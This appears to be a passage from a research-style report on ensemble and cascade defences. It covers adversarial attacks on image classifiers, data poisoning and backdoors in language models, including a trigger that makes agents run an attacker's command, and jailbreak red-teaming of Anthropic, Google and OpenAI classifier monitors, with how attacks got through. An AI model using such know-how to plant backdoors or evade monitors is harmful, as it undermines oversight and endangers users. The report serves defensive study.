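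By 2025, attacking several image classifiers at once was routine. *RAID* (2025), a benchmark for programs that detect AI-generated images, includes an algorithm that combines the gradients of several detectors to find one change to an image that fools them all, even when they resize the image differently.

A majority vote is harder to attack directly because a tiny change to the picture usually leaves the vote count the same, so the attacker has no gradient to follow. But the attacker can design the change against the average of the same networks' outputs and then submit the altered picture to the vote. Tramèr and colleagues did this to an ensemble of three networks that used different levels of numerical precision. The attack reduced the ensemble's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 1.5% with changes limited to 0.031, although the ensemble's designers had reported 13.5% with changes about three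 times as large.

The early tests missed these weaknesses partly because of *gradient masking*, in which the gradient does not help find the nearest adversarial example even though one exists. In the 2024 defence, random noise and CrossMax made the loss so uneven that the attack's small steps often got stuck. The error-correcting ensemble had an unstable calculation at its output, and the attack worked much better once Tramèr and colleagues removed it.

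Researchers can check whether an attack is strong enough to test a defence before trusting the result. Zhang and colleagues replaced the last layer of the 2024 network with one trained so that every picture was certain to have an adversarial example nearby. The attack from the original test found one only 60% of the time, so it was too weak to show that a defence worked.

### An attacker who has only a substitute

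Diversity among the models may be more useful when the attacker cannot examine the ensemble. Such an attacker can train a substitute model, alter images to fool it, and rely on those images to fool the ensemble too.

Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, designed a defence against attackers who use a substitute model's gradients because they don't know the real ones. During training, they penalised the networks for having similar gradients, measured by the cosine of the angle between them. If the cosine is 1, the small change to an image that most increases one network's loss also most increases the other's, while if it is 0, that change has almost no effect on the other's loss. An attacker who follows a substitute's gradient is therefore likely to fool fewer of the networks, though one who knows the real gradients can still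 look for a change that fools several.

The attacker had the same training pictures and network design, but not the finished ensemble. With five networks on CIFAR-10 and changes to the pictures limited to 0.03, the strongest attack reduced the ordinary ensemble's accuracy to 8.6% and the diverse ensemble's to 50.0%. On unaltered pictures, the diverse ensemble was less accurate than the ordinary one, at 84.0% compared with 88.9%. When the permitted change was three times larger, the diverse ensemble's accuracy under attack fell to 11.7%.

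This benefit may depend on the method. In *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020) tested Pang and colleagues' ensemble against an attacker who could submit pictures to it and train a substitute on its answers. The ensemble did slightly worse than a single undefended network on CIFAR-10 and about the same on a dataset of clothing pictures. Its gain was also below 25 percentage points when the attacker could not submit anything. They did not test Kariyappa and Qureshi's version.

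Another ensemble in the same study, Buffer Zones, did much better. Each of its networks first transforms the picture in its own secret way, and the system rejects the picture unless all the networks give it the same label. Against one of the strongest substitute attacks on CIFAR-10, it stopped 66.7 percentage points more altered pictures than an undefended network. Rejections also deprive the attacker of labels for training the substitute. However, accuracy on normal pictures fell by 17 percentage points, and the protection depends on keeping the transformations secret.

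### Making each member robust

By 2024, Zhang and colleagues could name only three approaches that had held up against strong attacks. The most common is *adversarial training*, in which developers repeatedly attack a network during training and teach it the correct labels for the altered pictures. Another is to calculate a guaranteed minimum level of robustness. The third, randomised smoothing, is a kind of ensemble in which one network, trained on noisy pictures, classifies perhaps 1,000 noisy copies of each new picture. The combined result has a statistical guarantee but takes far more computation than a single classification.

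Developers can also apply adversarial training to every member of an ensemble. Kariyappa and Qureshi tried a version of this by training their five networks on altered pictures designed against a separate network. Under the strongest substitute attack, the ensemble's accuracy was 65.9% with this training alone and 71.3% with diversity training added.

Pang and colleagues also reported an improvement, from 32.8% to 36.2%, when they added diversity to adversarially trained members. This is weak evidence, because they measured it with the same ten-step attacks that had made their main result look stronger than it was. Tramèr and colleagues add that many defences combining adversarial training with another method are less robust than adversarial training alone.

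*Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025), which deals with text rather than images, argues that fooling a majority of models is much harder than fooling one, but that vulnerable members limit what an ensemble can do. It cites an experiment in which texts altered to fool one classifier also fooled two others of different types 84.9% and 90.2% of the time. *Learning from Peers* (2025) proposes training an ensemble's members on pictures altered to fool the ensemble as a whole, so that they learn to cover the weaknesses they share.

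Zhang, Liu and Dong (2024), in *CARE*, compared ensembles for security software on five datasets of malware, network traffic and spam. Ordinary ensembles did not reliably improve robustness against adaptive attackers. An ensemble trained on several kinds of attack at once, with each kind weighted to make the ensemble as robust as possible, did resist them.

### Combining a robust model with an accurate one

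Adversarial training usually makes a network less accurate on normal pictures. A developer might therefore hope to get both robustness and accuracy by combining an adversarially trained network with an ordinary one.

Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, tried this with models that describe pictures. These models use an *image encoder*, a network that converts a picture into numbers for the language model to process. The researchers compared CLIP, a widely used ordinary encoder, with two robust encoders, AdvXL-G and AdvXL-H, alone and in pairs. A higher score means the models' descriptions more closely match ones that people wrote.

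| Encoders | Score on normal pictures | Score after an attack (limit 8/255) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 126.5 | 8.4 |
| AdvXL-G | 110.4 | 75.6 |
| AdvXL-H | 108.4 | 72.7 |
| AdvXL-G and AdvXL-H | 108.9 | 77.1 |
| AdvXL-G and CLIP | 125.9 | 10.9 |

Adding CLIP to a robust encoder restored nearly all the quality lost on normal pictures but removed most of the robustness. Two robust encoders together did slightly better on this task than either did alone, but they did no better than AdvXL-G on average across three sets of questions about pictures.

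Testing whether altered images that fool one model also fool the other would not have predicted that the mixed pair would fail. Images that Malik and colleagues altered to fool the model with CLIP had almost no effect on the model with AdvXL-G, which still scored 109.8. But when the researchers attacked the pair together, they only had to find a change that corrupted CLIP's output to the language model.

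A mixture of two classifiers can avoid this by limiting how much the ordinary one counts. Suppose each gives every category a probability, and the system uses

mixed score = (1 − w) × ordinary classifier's score + w × robust classifier's score

At worst, an attacker makes the ordinary classifier assign a probability of 1 to a wrong category, which gives that category an advantage of 1 − w. If the robust classifier still puts the right category ahead by a margin m, it gives the right category an advantage of w·m. The ensemble still chooses the right category whenever m is greater than (1 − w)/w. With w at 0.8, the robust classifier needs a margin of more than 0.25.

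The same calculation shows when the mixture can correct the robust classifier's mistakes on normal pictures. If the ordinary classifier chooses the right category with full confidence, the mixture will too, as long as the robust classifier scores a wrong category less than 0.25 above the right one. The mixture therefore works best when the robust classifier has high confidence in its correct answers under attack and low confidence in its mistakes on normal pictures. If its confidence is equally low in both cases, the mixture gains accuracy on normal pictures but loses robustness.

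## Voting among models trained on separate data, against poisoning

In *data poisoning*, an attacker tampers with the examples a model learns from. Developers collect much of their training data from the public web, where anyone can post, so the attacker may not need access to the developer's computers. Some poisoning makes the model mislabel one particular input. Other poisoning plants a *backdoor*, so the model behaves normally until its input contains a certain word or pattern, called the trigger.

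A vote among models can have a mathematical guarantee that covers every poisoning attack below a certain size, provided the developer trains each model on separate data. Most of the image ensembles in the previous section had no guarantee.

### One poisoned example, one vote

The basic method comes from *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020). A fixed rule, called a hash function, assigns each training example to one of k groups. For pictures, the rule adds up the pixel values, divides the total by k and uses the remainder as the group number. The developer then trains one model on each group. All k models vote on each new picture, and the most common answer wins.

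The rule that assigns each training example to a group must depend only on that example. If the developer assigned examples to groups in rotation, inserting one near the start would move every later example to a different group and could change all the models. Training must also be repeatable, so that the same group always produces the same model. Levine and Feizi therefore sort the examples in each group and fix the random numbers used in training.

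Inserting or deleting one example now changes one group, and so at most one model. At worst, that model switches its vote from the winner to the runner-up, which takes one vote from the first and gives one to the second. Each poisoned example therefore narrows the gap by at most two votes. If the winner has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the result cannot change as long as the number of insertions and deletions is no more than

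r = ⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t)/2⌋

The brackets mean rounding down, and t is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 if it would go to the winner. With more than two possible answers, the developer calculates r for each losing answer and uses the smallest result.

Suppose 250 models vote on a picture, with 130 for cat, 80 for dog and 40 for other animals. If an attacker switches 25 models from cat to dog, the 50-vote gap closes and cat and dog have 105 votes each. Cat still wins if ties go to cat. If ties go to dog, dog wins, so the guarantee covers only 24 changes. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because it deletes the old version from one group and may put the new version in another. The same vote can therefore withstand 12 altered examples.

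None of the models has to resist poisoning, because the calculation assumes that one bad example gives the attacker complete control of a model. The calculation also requires no assumption about ρ, the correlation between the models' errors. But it guarantees only that poisoning will not change the answer, which may be wrong even without poisoning.

### The cost in accuracy

Levine and Feizi therefore measured *certified accuracy*, the share of test pictures that the vote labels correctly, with a guarantee that a given number of poisoned examples would not change the label. Besides MNIST and CIFAR-10, they used GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs in 43 categories. The third column of the table gives the largest number of insertions or deletions at which certified accuracy was still at least 50%.

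| Collection and number of training pictures | Models | Poisoned examples withstood | Accuracy of the vote without poisoning | Average accuracy of one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 60,000 | 1,200 | 448 | 95.9% | 77.0% |
| MNIST, 60,000 | 3,000 | 509 | 93.4% | 49.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 | 50 | 9 | 70.2% | 56.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 | 250 | 5 | 55.7% | 35.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 | 1,000 | Never reached 50% | 44.5% | 23.2% |
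| GTSRB, 39,209 | 50 | 20 | 89.2% | 73.9% |
| GTSRB, 39,209 | 100 | 4 | 55.9% | 35.6% |

The guarantee cannot exceed half the number of models, so a larger guarantee requires more models, which leaves each with less training data. With 1,000 models on CIFAR-10, each model trains on about 50 pictures, or five per category. Voting recovers much but not all of the lost accuracy, especially on MNIST. Even the 50-model vote on CIFAR-10 was far less accurate than the previous section's conventionally trained ensemble of five networks (88.9%), although the two used different network designs.

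*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) reports that the method's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is more than 46% against 10 poisoned examples (0.02% of the training set) and about 34% against 20. These are worst-case figures because they allow the attacker to choose a different set of poisoned examples for each test picture, while a real attacker has to choose one set for all of them.

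A variant of the method shows how much of the loss comes from the shortage of data. If the attacker can change labels but not pictures, every model can safely learn general visual features from all the pictures and take labels only from its own group. With this change, a vote among 1,000 models on CIFAR-10 was 89.0% accurate, and the classifications of at least half the test pictures withstood 392 changed labels. The developer has to be sure that the pictures are clean, which is a strong assumption for material from the web.

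### Refinements

Conventional ensembles often train each member on a random half of the data, because this helps accuracy. Levine and Feizi point out that one poisoned example would then be in the training data of half the members.

Wang and his co-authors found that planned overlap between the models' training data can still improve the guarantee. Their method, Finite Aggregation, cuts the data into smaller pieces, gives each piece to d models and trains d times as many models. A poisoned example reaches the same share of the models as before, but the developer knows which ones each example can reach. If some of those models already vote for the attacker's preferred answer, the attacker gains nothing by controlling them, and the developer can account for this when calculating the guarantee. Certified accuracy rose by up to 3.1 percentage points on MNIST, 3.9 on CIFAR-10 and 4.8 on GTSRB.

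*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) uses votes that the original method wastes. In the example above, 40 models chose neither cat nor dog. In a second round, every model votes for whichever of the two it scores higher. If 30 of the 40 score cat higher, the result is 160 to 90, and the second round can withstand 35 changes instead of 25. The attacker could also interfere with the first round, for instance by getting a different animal into the run-off, so the overall guarantee is the smaller of the two rounds' limits. Adding a run-off to Finite Aggregation raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by up to another 4.7 points. In some cases, the original method with a run-off also beat Finite Aggregation while using about a thirty-second of the computation for training.

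There may be little room to improve the guarantee. If a model needs n examples to learn a task, N examples can train at most N/n competent models on separate data, and voting among them can be guaranteed to withstand at most half that many poisoned examples. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes an upper limit on the poisoning that any defence could withstand. If the conjecture is right, voting among models that learn as efficiently as possible comes within a constant factor of that limit.

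### Extending the vote to language models

A language model writes each token, or fragment of text, based on the tokens before it, so changing an early token can change everything after it. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, dealt with this partly by having the models vote on every token before any of them continues.

In their largest test, the researchers made 500 copies of a language model with about a billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They gave each copy further training, or *fine-tuning*, on its own 100 examples of requests and the software tools that should handle them. In the median test case, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 of the 50,000 examples to make the vote produce a different valid tool call. The vote chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model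 without fine-tuning. However, an answer took 150 seconds instead of 0.3 on a single graphics processor. Running the models in parallel would remove the delay, but the developer would have to pay for the extra hardware.

Longer answers are harder to protect. With 20 models and a simple vote on each token, the guarantee covered on average about the first six tokens of an answer against one poisoned example, and less than one token against nine. The vote did much better against an actual attack. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the training data, far more than the guarantee could cover, to make models bring up a chosen subject. When the subject was Tesla, the attack succeeded 48.9% of the time against a single model and 5.7% against the ensemble. However, they used an existing attack, and an attacker who adapted to the ensemble might do better.

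All 500 versions in the tool test started from the same pretrained model, so the guarantee covers only the fine-tuning examples. A backdoor already in the pretrained model could be in all 500 versions.

### Answering from each document separately

Many products use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model searches a collection of documents and answers from what it finds. An attacker who gets a false document into the collection can change the answer without altering the training data.

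RobustRAG, the system in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024), applies the same counting argument to search results. It divides the retrieved passages into groups, has the model answer from each group alone, and combines the answers. If a search returns ten passages and an attacker wrote two of them, answering from each passage separately limits the attacker to influencing two of the ten answers. The same model can write all ten, because the protection comes from keeping the passages apart.

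Counting written answers is harder than counting labels. A model asked for the highest mountain might answer "Mount Everest", "Sagarmatha" or "Everest is the highest", which are all correct but would split a simple vote. Ghitu and Wicker summarise RobustRAG's two ways of combining written answers. The first collects keywords that recur across the answers and has the model write a final answer from them. The second combines the probabilities that the separate runs give each possible next token, and accepts a token only if it leads by a clear margin.

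Strict separation makes it hard to answer a question that requires facts from two passages. A newer system, *PRA-RAG* (2026), draws several groups of three from the retrieved texts and combines their results numerically. With eight texts, each appears in three-eighths of the possible groups, so a poisoned text has more influence than it would under strict separation. The standard test of PRA-RAG is also fairly mild, because it poisons 20% of eight retrieved texts, rounded down to one.

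### How few documents an attacker needs

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that poisoning a larger model takes about as many documents as poisoning a smaller one. Researchers used to describe poisoning by the share of training data an attacker controlled, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so a fixed share would mean more poisoned documents. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, mostly on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each containing some ordinary text, a trigger and then gibberish.

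With 250 documents, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger, but 100 were not enough for any of them. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text and 0.0035% of the smallest model's. Fine-tuning gave similar results. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German after a trigger, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000.

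Replacing a 13-billion-parameter model with several 600-million-parameter models trained on the same web text does not protect against this attack. The same 250 poisoned documents would reach every model, and they were enough to plant the backdoor in models of either size. When the trigger appeared, the models would probably all fail together. Buying the small models from different companies might not help either, if those companies collected their text from the same websites.

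Separate training data would help, but a guarantee against 250 poisoned documents requires a lead of at least 500 votes, and therefore at least 500 models, even if they all agree. Dividing the largest model's 260 billion training tokens among 500 models would leave each with 520 million. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with 26 million parameters, one five-hundredth the size of the largest model.

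Fewer groups might be enough in practice, because the experiments suggest that one document is not enough to take over a model. With ten groups, 250 poisoned documents would average 25 per model. An attacker who knew the hash function could write documents that fell into chosen groups, but would need about 1,500 to put 250 in each of six groups, a majority. The attacker would need six times as many documents, but each model would train on a tenth of the data.

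That extra work may not be much of an obstacle. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that a comment planted on a web page has a 0.13% chance of ending up in a training set. At that rate, an attacker would have to plant comments on about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents included, or about 1.2 million pages for 1,500. The paper describes between 100,000 and a million pages as feasible with automated commenting.

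The figure of 250 poisoned documents may not apply to more harmful backdoors, or to models that get further training. Souly and colleagues planted the language-switching backdoor in a 6.9-billion-parameter model, then almost eliminated it by training the model to answer in English. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to plant a backdoor that would survive ordinary fine-tuning and make an AI agent run a malicious command on its user's computer. The backdoor failed in all five runs with 250 poisoned documents.

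Poisoning 0.1% of a training set of 100 billion tokens produced a working backdoor. The trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic", and each agent had 32 tries at every request. The agent ran the attacker's command at least once on 92.7% of requests with a 4-billion-parameter model, 51.9% with 1.7 billion and 13.1% with 0.6 billion. All three models were trained on the same amount of data. Replacing a large model with several small ones might therefore weaken this kind of backdoor, but the benefit would come from the models' smaller size, not from their number.

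### Why the guarantee does not cover jailbreaks

Partition voting works when the data an attacker might tamper with comes in pieces that the developer can count and keep apart, and enough of those pieces are clean. Training examples and retrieved passages can meet these conditions. A jailbreak does not, because the user writes the whole prompt and every model has to read it. One prompt can change all 250 votes in the earlier example, so a lead of 50 does not protect against it. Dividing the prompt among the models would not help either, because the attacker wrote all of it and no clean part remains to outvote the rest. The same is true of a single malicious email.

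Some attacks on finished models do meet the conditions. If an attacker can cover only a small patch of a picture, for example with a sticker on a road sign, a developer can give each classifier a different region of the picture and take a vote among their outputs. Levine and Feizi used this approach in earlier work. The approach gives no guarantee against the attacks in the previous section, which can change every pixel slightly.

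A backdoor attack changes both the training data and the input. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) treats backdoors as covered by the guarantee against poisoning, on the assumption that the trigger has no effect unless the attacker has also poisoned the training data. The relevant vote is then the one on the input containing the trigger. The guarantee does not help against a pattern that fools models trained on clean data, because that attack only alters the input. Ghitu and Wicker are more cautious and list triggered backdoors and attacks through prompts among the problems they leave open.

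The developer also cannot observe how many training examples are poisoned, and so cannot be sure the number is below the limit. An attacker who wins the vote can do as much damage as one who compromises a single model. Since developers cannot guarantee clean data, Hu and colleagues recommend controlling what the finished agent can do, for example by running it in an isolated environment with few permissions and requiring a person to approve risky commands.

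## Anthropic's cascade of classifiers against jailbreaks

Voting among models trained on separate data does not guarantee protection against jailbreaks, and developers of large chatbots rely on guard classifiers instead. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has built several versions of a system called Constitutional Classifiers to stop users from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

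The name comes from a "constitution", a set of written rules from which Anthropic generates artificial training examples. The rules allow help with college chemistry homework, for example, but not with making the most tightly controlled toxic chemicals. Anthropic reports that the first version, from 2025, cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It also increased compute use by 23.7% and refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points.

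*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a successor that uses much less compute and combines a cascade with a small ensemble. A linear probe, which reads the internal activity of the model it protects, checks every exchange (a user's prompt and the model's answer). It escalates about 5.5% of exchanges to a small language model, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 that Anthropic trained further. The system then combines the two scores and stops the answer if the result is too high.

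### Judging an answer together with its prompt

The first version used one classifier for prompts and another for answers. Both could miss an attack that was recognisable only from the prompt and answer together. For instance, if a prompt defines code words and the answer uses them, a classifier that processes only the answer can misclassify it as harmless.

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with a single *exchange classifier*. It reads the prompt, then checks the answer as the model writes it and can interrupt at any point.

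Anthropic compared the two designs by offering rewards of up to $25,000 or $35,000, depending on the round, for breaking them. Participants tried to find one technique that would make Claude answer eight forbidden questions about weapons. A language model graded each answer against a list of details that an unguarded model would give. The researchers counted a technique as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail of the unguarded model's answer.

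Participants found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts against the separate classifiers, and two in 226,000 attempts against the exchange classifier. The rate per attempt fell by more than half even though one model had replaced two, so the improvement did not come from combining models. Some of it may have come from using a larger model to check answers, since the first version's answer classifier was smaller than its prompt classifier. The exchange classifier used 50% more compute than the two separate classifiers together.

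### Why the first stage can afford many false alarms

If every flag from the probe led to a refusal, Anthropic would have to keep flags extremely rare to avoid annoying many students and scientists. Instead, the probe escalates flagged exchanges to a second stage, which only takes more computing time. In a month of tests on real traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges. The second stage cleared about 99% of those, and the complete system flagged 0.05% of all exchanges for refusal.

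Lowering a classifier's threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless requests. The probe can flag 110 times as many exchanges as the system finally refuses, so Anthropic can set the probe's threshold low enough that even attacks that raise its score only slightly reach the second stage.

The running cost is calculated in the same way as for the cascade of email filters above. In an intermediate version, the first stage was a language model that cost about a third as much as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. If the second stage costs 1 unit per exchange, that cascade costs an average of 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units. The final version's first stage is a probe, which costs almost nothing, so the average falls to about 0.055 units. This is roughly an eighth of the intermediate version's cost, which matches the saving that Cunningham and colleagues report.

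The second stage combines its own judgement with the probe's:

combined score = 0.55 × probe's score + 0.45 × language model's score

The scores are *logits*, the natural logarithms of the odds, so a probability p becomes ln(p/(1 − p)). Suppose the probe gives an exchange a 70% probability of being harmful and the language model gives it 10%. Their logits are 0.85 and −2.20, and the combined score is −0.52, equivalent to 37%. If the probe had given 99% and the language model 20%, the combined result would be 87%. Neither classifier can decide the result alone, so a confident score from one can outweigh a doubtful score from the other. This helps when the confident classifier is right, but it also lets an attacker cancel out a high score from one classifier by pushing the other's score low enough.

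### How the probe works

As a language model processes each token, every layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. The probe multiplies each number by a weight learned in training and adds up the results. The protected model calculates its activations anyway, so the only extra work is this multiplication and addition.

The probe needs about 377,000 operations per token for a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer. A separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about eight billion operations per token, or about 21,000 times as many.

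The probe is harder to train than to run. Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but the probe must give a score after every token so that the system can stop an answer partway through. If a harmful exchange and a harmless one begin with the same innocent sentences, ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% score for those sentences, because half of the examples containing them are labelled "harmful".

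Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to deal with this. They averaged the scores over 16 consecutive tokens, so that a single odd token would not set off an alarm. They also gave each position t in the text a weight in training that depended on its averaged score z_t:

weight of position t = exp(z_t/τ) / (sum of exp(z_s/τ) over all positions s)

The parameter τ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. At the chosen value of 1, a position with a score of 3 counts about 55 times as much as one with a score of −1. The harmless opening of a harmful exchange therefore has little effect on training, so the probe can learn to give it a low score. In a harmless exchange, any position with a high score counts heavily, which trains the probe to avoid confident false alarms.

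The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, all by participants whose attacks were not in its training data. They set every classifier to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the probe, which did almost as well as the Haiku 4.5 classifier and better than a language model about a third of that size. However, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than either classifier. This weakness matters less in a first stage that does not refuse anything.

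### The four systems compared

The table shows the results for the four systems. Compute is the extra computing cost of the safeguards relative to the first row.

| System | Compute | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Rate per thousand attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
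| Cascade of two language models | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and language model combined | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The cascade of two language models was about as hard to break as the single exchange classifier and used less than a fifth as much compute. A newer, more efficient second-stage model reduced compute by a factor of three on its own, and the cascade and other changes reduced it by a further factor of about 1.8.

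The final system has the lowest vulnerability rate, but that rate is based on a single high-risk vulnerability found in 198,000 attempts. At the first system's rate, the same number of attempts would produce 3.7 on average, with about a 12% chance of producing one or none. The evidence that judging whole exchanges helps is stronger. Participants found eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts against the three systems that do this, compared with about 19 expected at the first system's rate. The differences among those three systems are too small to rank them.

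The attempts were also not independent trials. Participants made about 114 attempts an hour over an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, so many attempts were probably small variations on one another. The vulnerability they found took 30 hours to develop, which may be more relevant to a determined attacker than the success rate per attempt.

Anthropic also tested the systems under different conditions. The first system protected Claude Sonnet 3.7, the next two protected Claude Opus 4, and the last protected Claude Sonnet 4.5. Before testing the two cascades, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, changed the rewards and gave participants sample questions with grading criteria. Some of these changes were meant to make the attackers more effective, so the comparison may understate the cascades' improvement.

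A stricter measure is the number of *universal jailbreaks* found, meaning single techniques that get answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Participants found four against the separate classifiers, one against the exchange classifier, which took 100 hours to find, and none against either cascade. However, experts working outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade of two language models, using substantial effort and automated tools. That cascade had already gone through 569,000 attempts without one, so finding none in 198,000 attempts on the final system is only modest evidence that none exists.

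The size of the drop in refusals also depends on the baseline. The final system's rate of 0.05% is, as Anthropic says, an 87% drop from the 0.38% reported in 2025. But when Cunningham and colleagues ran their own version of the older design, it refused 0.073% of traffic, and the drop from that baseline is about a third. The final system also refused slightly more traffic than the two intermediate systems.

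Attackers who get past the classifiers may receive worse answers, which slightly limits the damage. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, but two techniques for evading the older classifiers lowered its score to 32.3% and 49%. Cunningham and colleagues expect that attackers could find techniques that reduce answer quality less. They also found that bugs in the software around the classifiers could act as jailbreaks, so even a perfect classifier would depend on the code connecting it to the model.

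### Whether the probe and the language model fail differently

The 7,000 recorded attacks provide a more direct test of whether combining the two classifiers made the final system more secure, which red-teaming (paying people to attack the system) could not show. Cunningham and colleagues combined pairs of classifiers by taking weighted averages of their scores, and again set each pair to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations.

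The probe and the Haiku 4.5 classifier together let through the fewest attacks, far fewer than either alone. Pairing the Haiku 4.5 classifier with the smaller language model helped only modestly, even though running two language models takes more compute. The probe's scores were less correlated with the Haiku 4.5 classifier's scores than the smaller language model's were. This fits the argument for using varied models, since the probe uses another model's internal activations instead of processing the text itself as both language models do.

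However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of variety. The probe was also a better classifier than the smaller language model, so it would probably have been the better partner even if its errors had been as correlated with Haiku's as the smaller model's were. The researchers measured the correlation between scores on attack attempts, not how often two classifiers missed the same attack.

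Another weakness of the test is that the researchers chose each pair's weights to let through the fewest attacks in the same data they used to report the result, which tends to make every pair look better than it would on new attacks. This probably matters little for the probe and Haiku 4.5, because equal weights worked almost as well. The attacks were also recordings of attempts on other systems, so none came from someone trying to fool this pair.

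Anthropic argues that probes are harder to fool because an attacker can manipulate a model's output more easily than its internal activity. The tests do not establish this about the probe alone, because participants attacked the whole system and the recorded attacks did not target the probe.

### Google's tests on requests for cyberattacks

Anthropic tested its system only on questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Computer security may be harder, because a request for help with an attack can look much like one from someone defending a network. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar cascade for computer security at Google DeepMind. Google now uses the probes in its Gemini models.

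Google's cascade has two thresholds. The probe allows requests with low scores and blocks those with high scores, and only those in between go to a language model. This saves money on obvious attacks, but unlike Anthropic's probe, Google's can block a request without the language model checking it.

The table compares the errors of the researchers' chosen probe with those of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model they prompted to classify the same requests.

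| Type of request | Probe's errors | Gemini 2.5 Flash's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, in a very long prompt | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Harmful, developed over several messages | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Harmful, with a publicly known jailbreak | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Harmful, newly disguised by another model | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Harmless question about security | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless coding request | 0.7% | 0.3% |

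Each classifier was clearly better on some kinds of request, so combining them could plausibly help. When the cascade consulted Flash on about 8% of requests, its overall error was lower than that of either classifier alone, but the margins of error were wide and most of them overlapped. The error measure counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

A probe can also fail badly on inputs unlike its training examples. A simple linear probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 99% of attacks in very long prompts (some about a million tokens) because the harmless text diluted the harmful part. The selected probe instead averages scores within every run of ten tokens and uses the highest average. Anthropic cut every exchange to 20,000 tokens in its tests on recorded attacks, so those tests do not show how its probe would handle prompts this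 long.

Kramár and colleagues state that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. Every classifier they tested missed a substantial share of the newly disguised requests or raised many false alarms.

### OpenAI's two-tier biology monitor

OpenAI describes a similar design in its 2025 system card for GPT-5, a report on the model's safety testing. A fast classifier first checks whether a conversation is about biology. If it is, a reasoning model decides whether the answer falls into a dangerous category and whether the user may see it. The system monitors user messages, calls to outside tools and final answers.

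OpenAI's first tier checks whether the subject is biology, while Anthropic's probe checks for harm. Recognising biology is easier than recognising a disguised request for a weapon, so it suits a small model. But harmless biology questions also go to the expensive second tier, so the running cost depends on how often people ask about biology.

In OpenAI's tests, the first tier recognised 96.0% of conversations about biology, and 73.7% of the conversations it flagged were about biology. The second tier caught 83.8% of dangerous answers in a deliberately difficult set that included jailbreaks an earlier version had missed. Only 64.7% of the answers it flagged were dangerous. OpenAI accepted more false refusals in order to catch more attacks. False refusals are a greater problem in the second tier because its flags can block an answer.

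Outside tests suggest that the monitor stops many attacks that get past the model's own training. Gray Swan, a company that runs contests for attacking AI systems, collected 277 successful jailbreaks of the model in 28,367 attempts. OpenAI reviewed 60 examples and concluded that the monitor would have blocked 58 and that the other two were grading errors. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, had access to non-public details of the monitor, which made its testers closer to adaptive attackers. They found one jailbreak that got past every layer, and OpenAI began work on a fix.

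OpenAI later added *activation classifiers*, which use the model's internal activity. It introduced them with GPT-5.6 to detect misuse for cyberattacks, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that OpenAI separately trained the classifiers and the model's refusals of dangerous biology requests "to decorrelate our safeguards". Separate training is a reasonable way to pursue low correlation but does not guarantee it, as the separately written programs in the 1986 experiment showed.

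### A later independent test

In February 2026, UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported that an automated method found universal jailbreaks against both Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. The announcement does not specify which version of Anthropic's system the researchers tested, so the result may not apply to the probe-based cascade.

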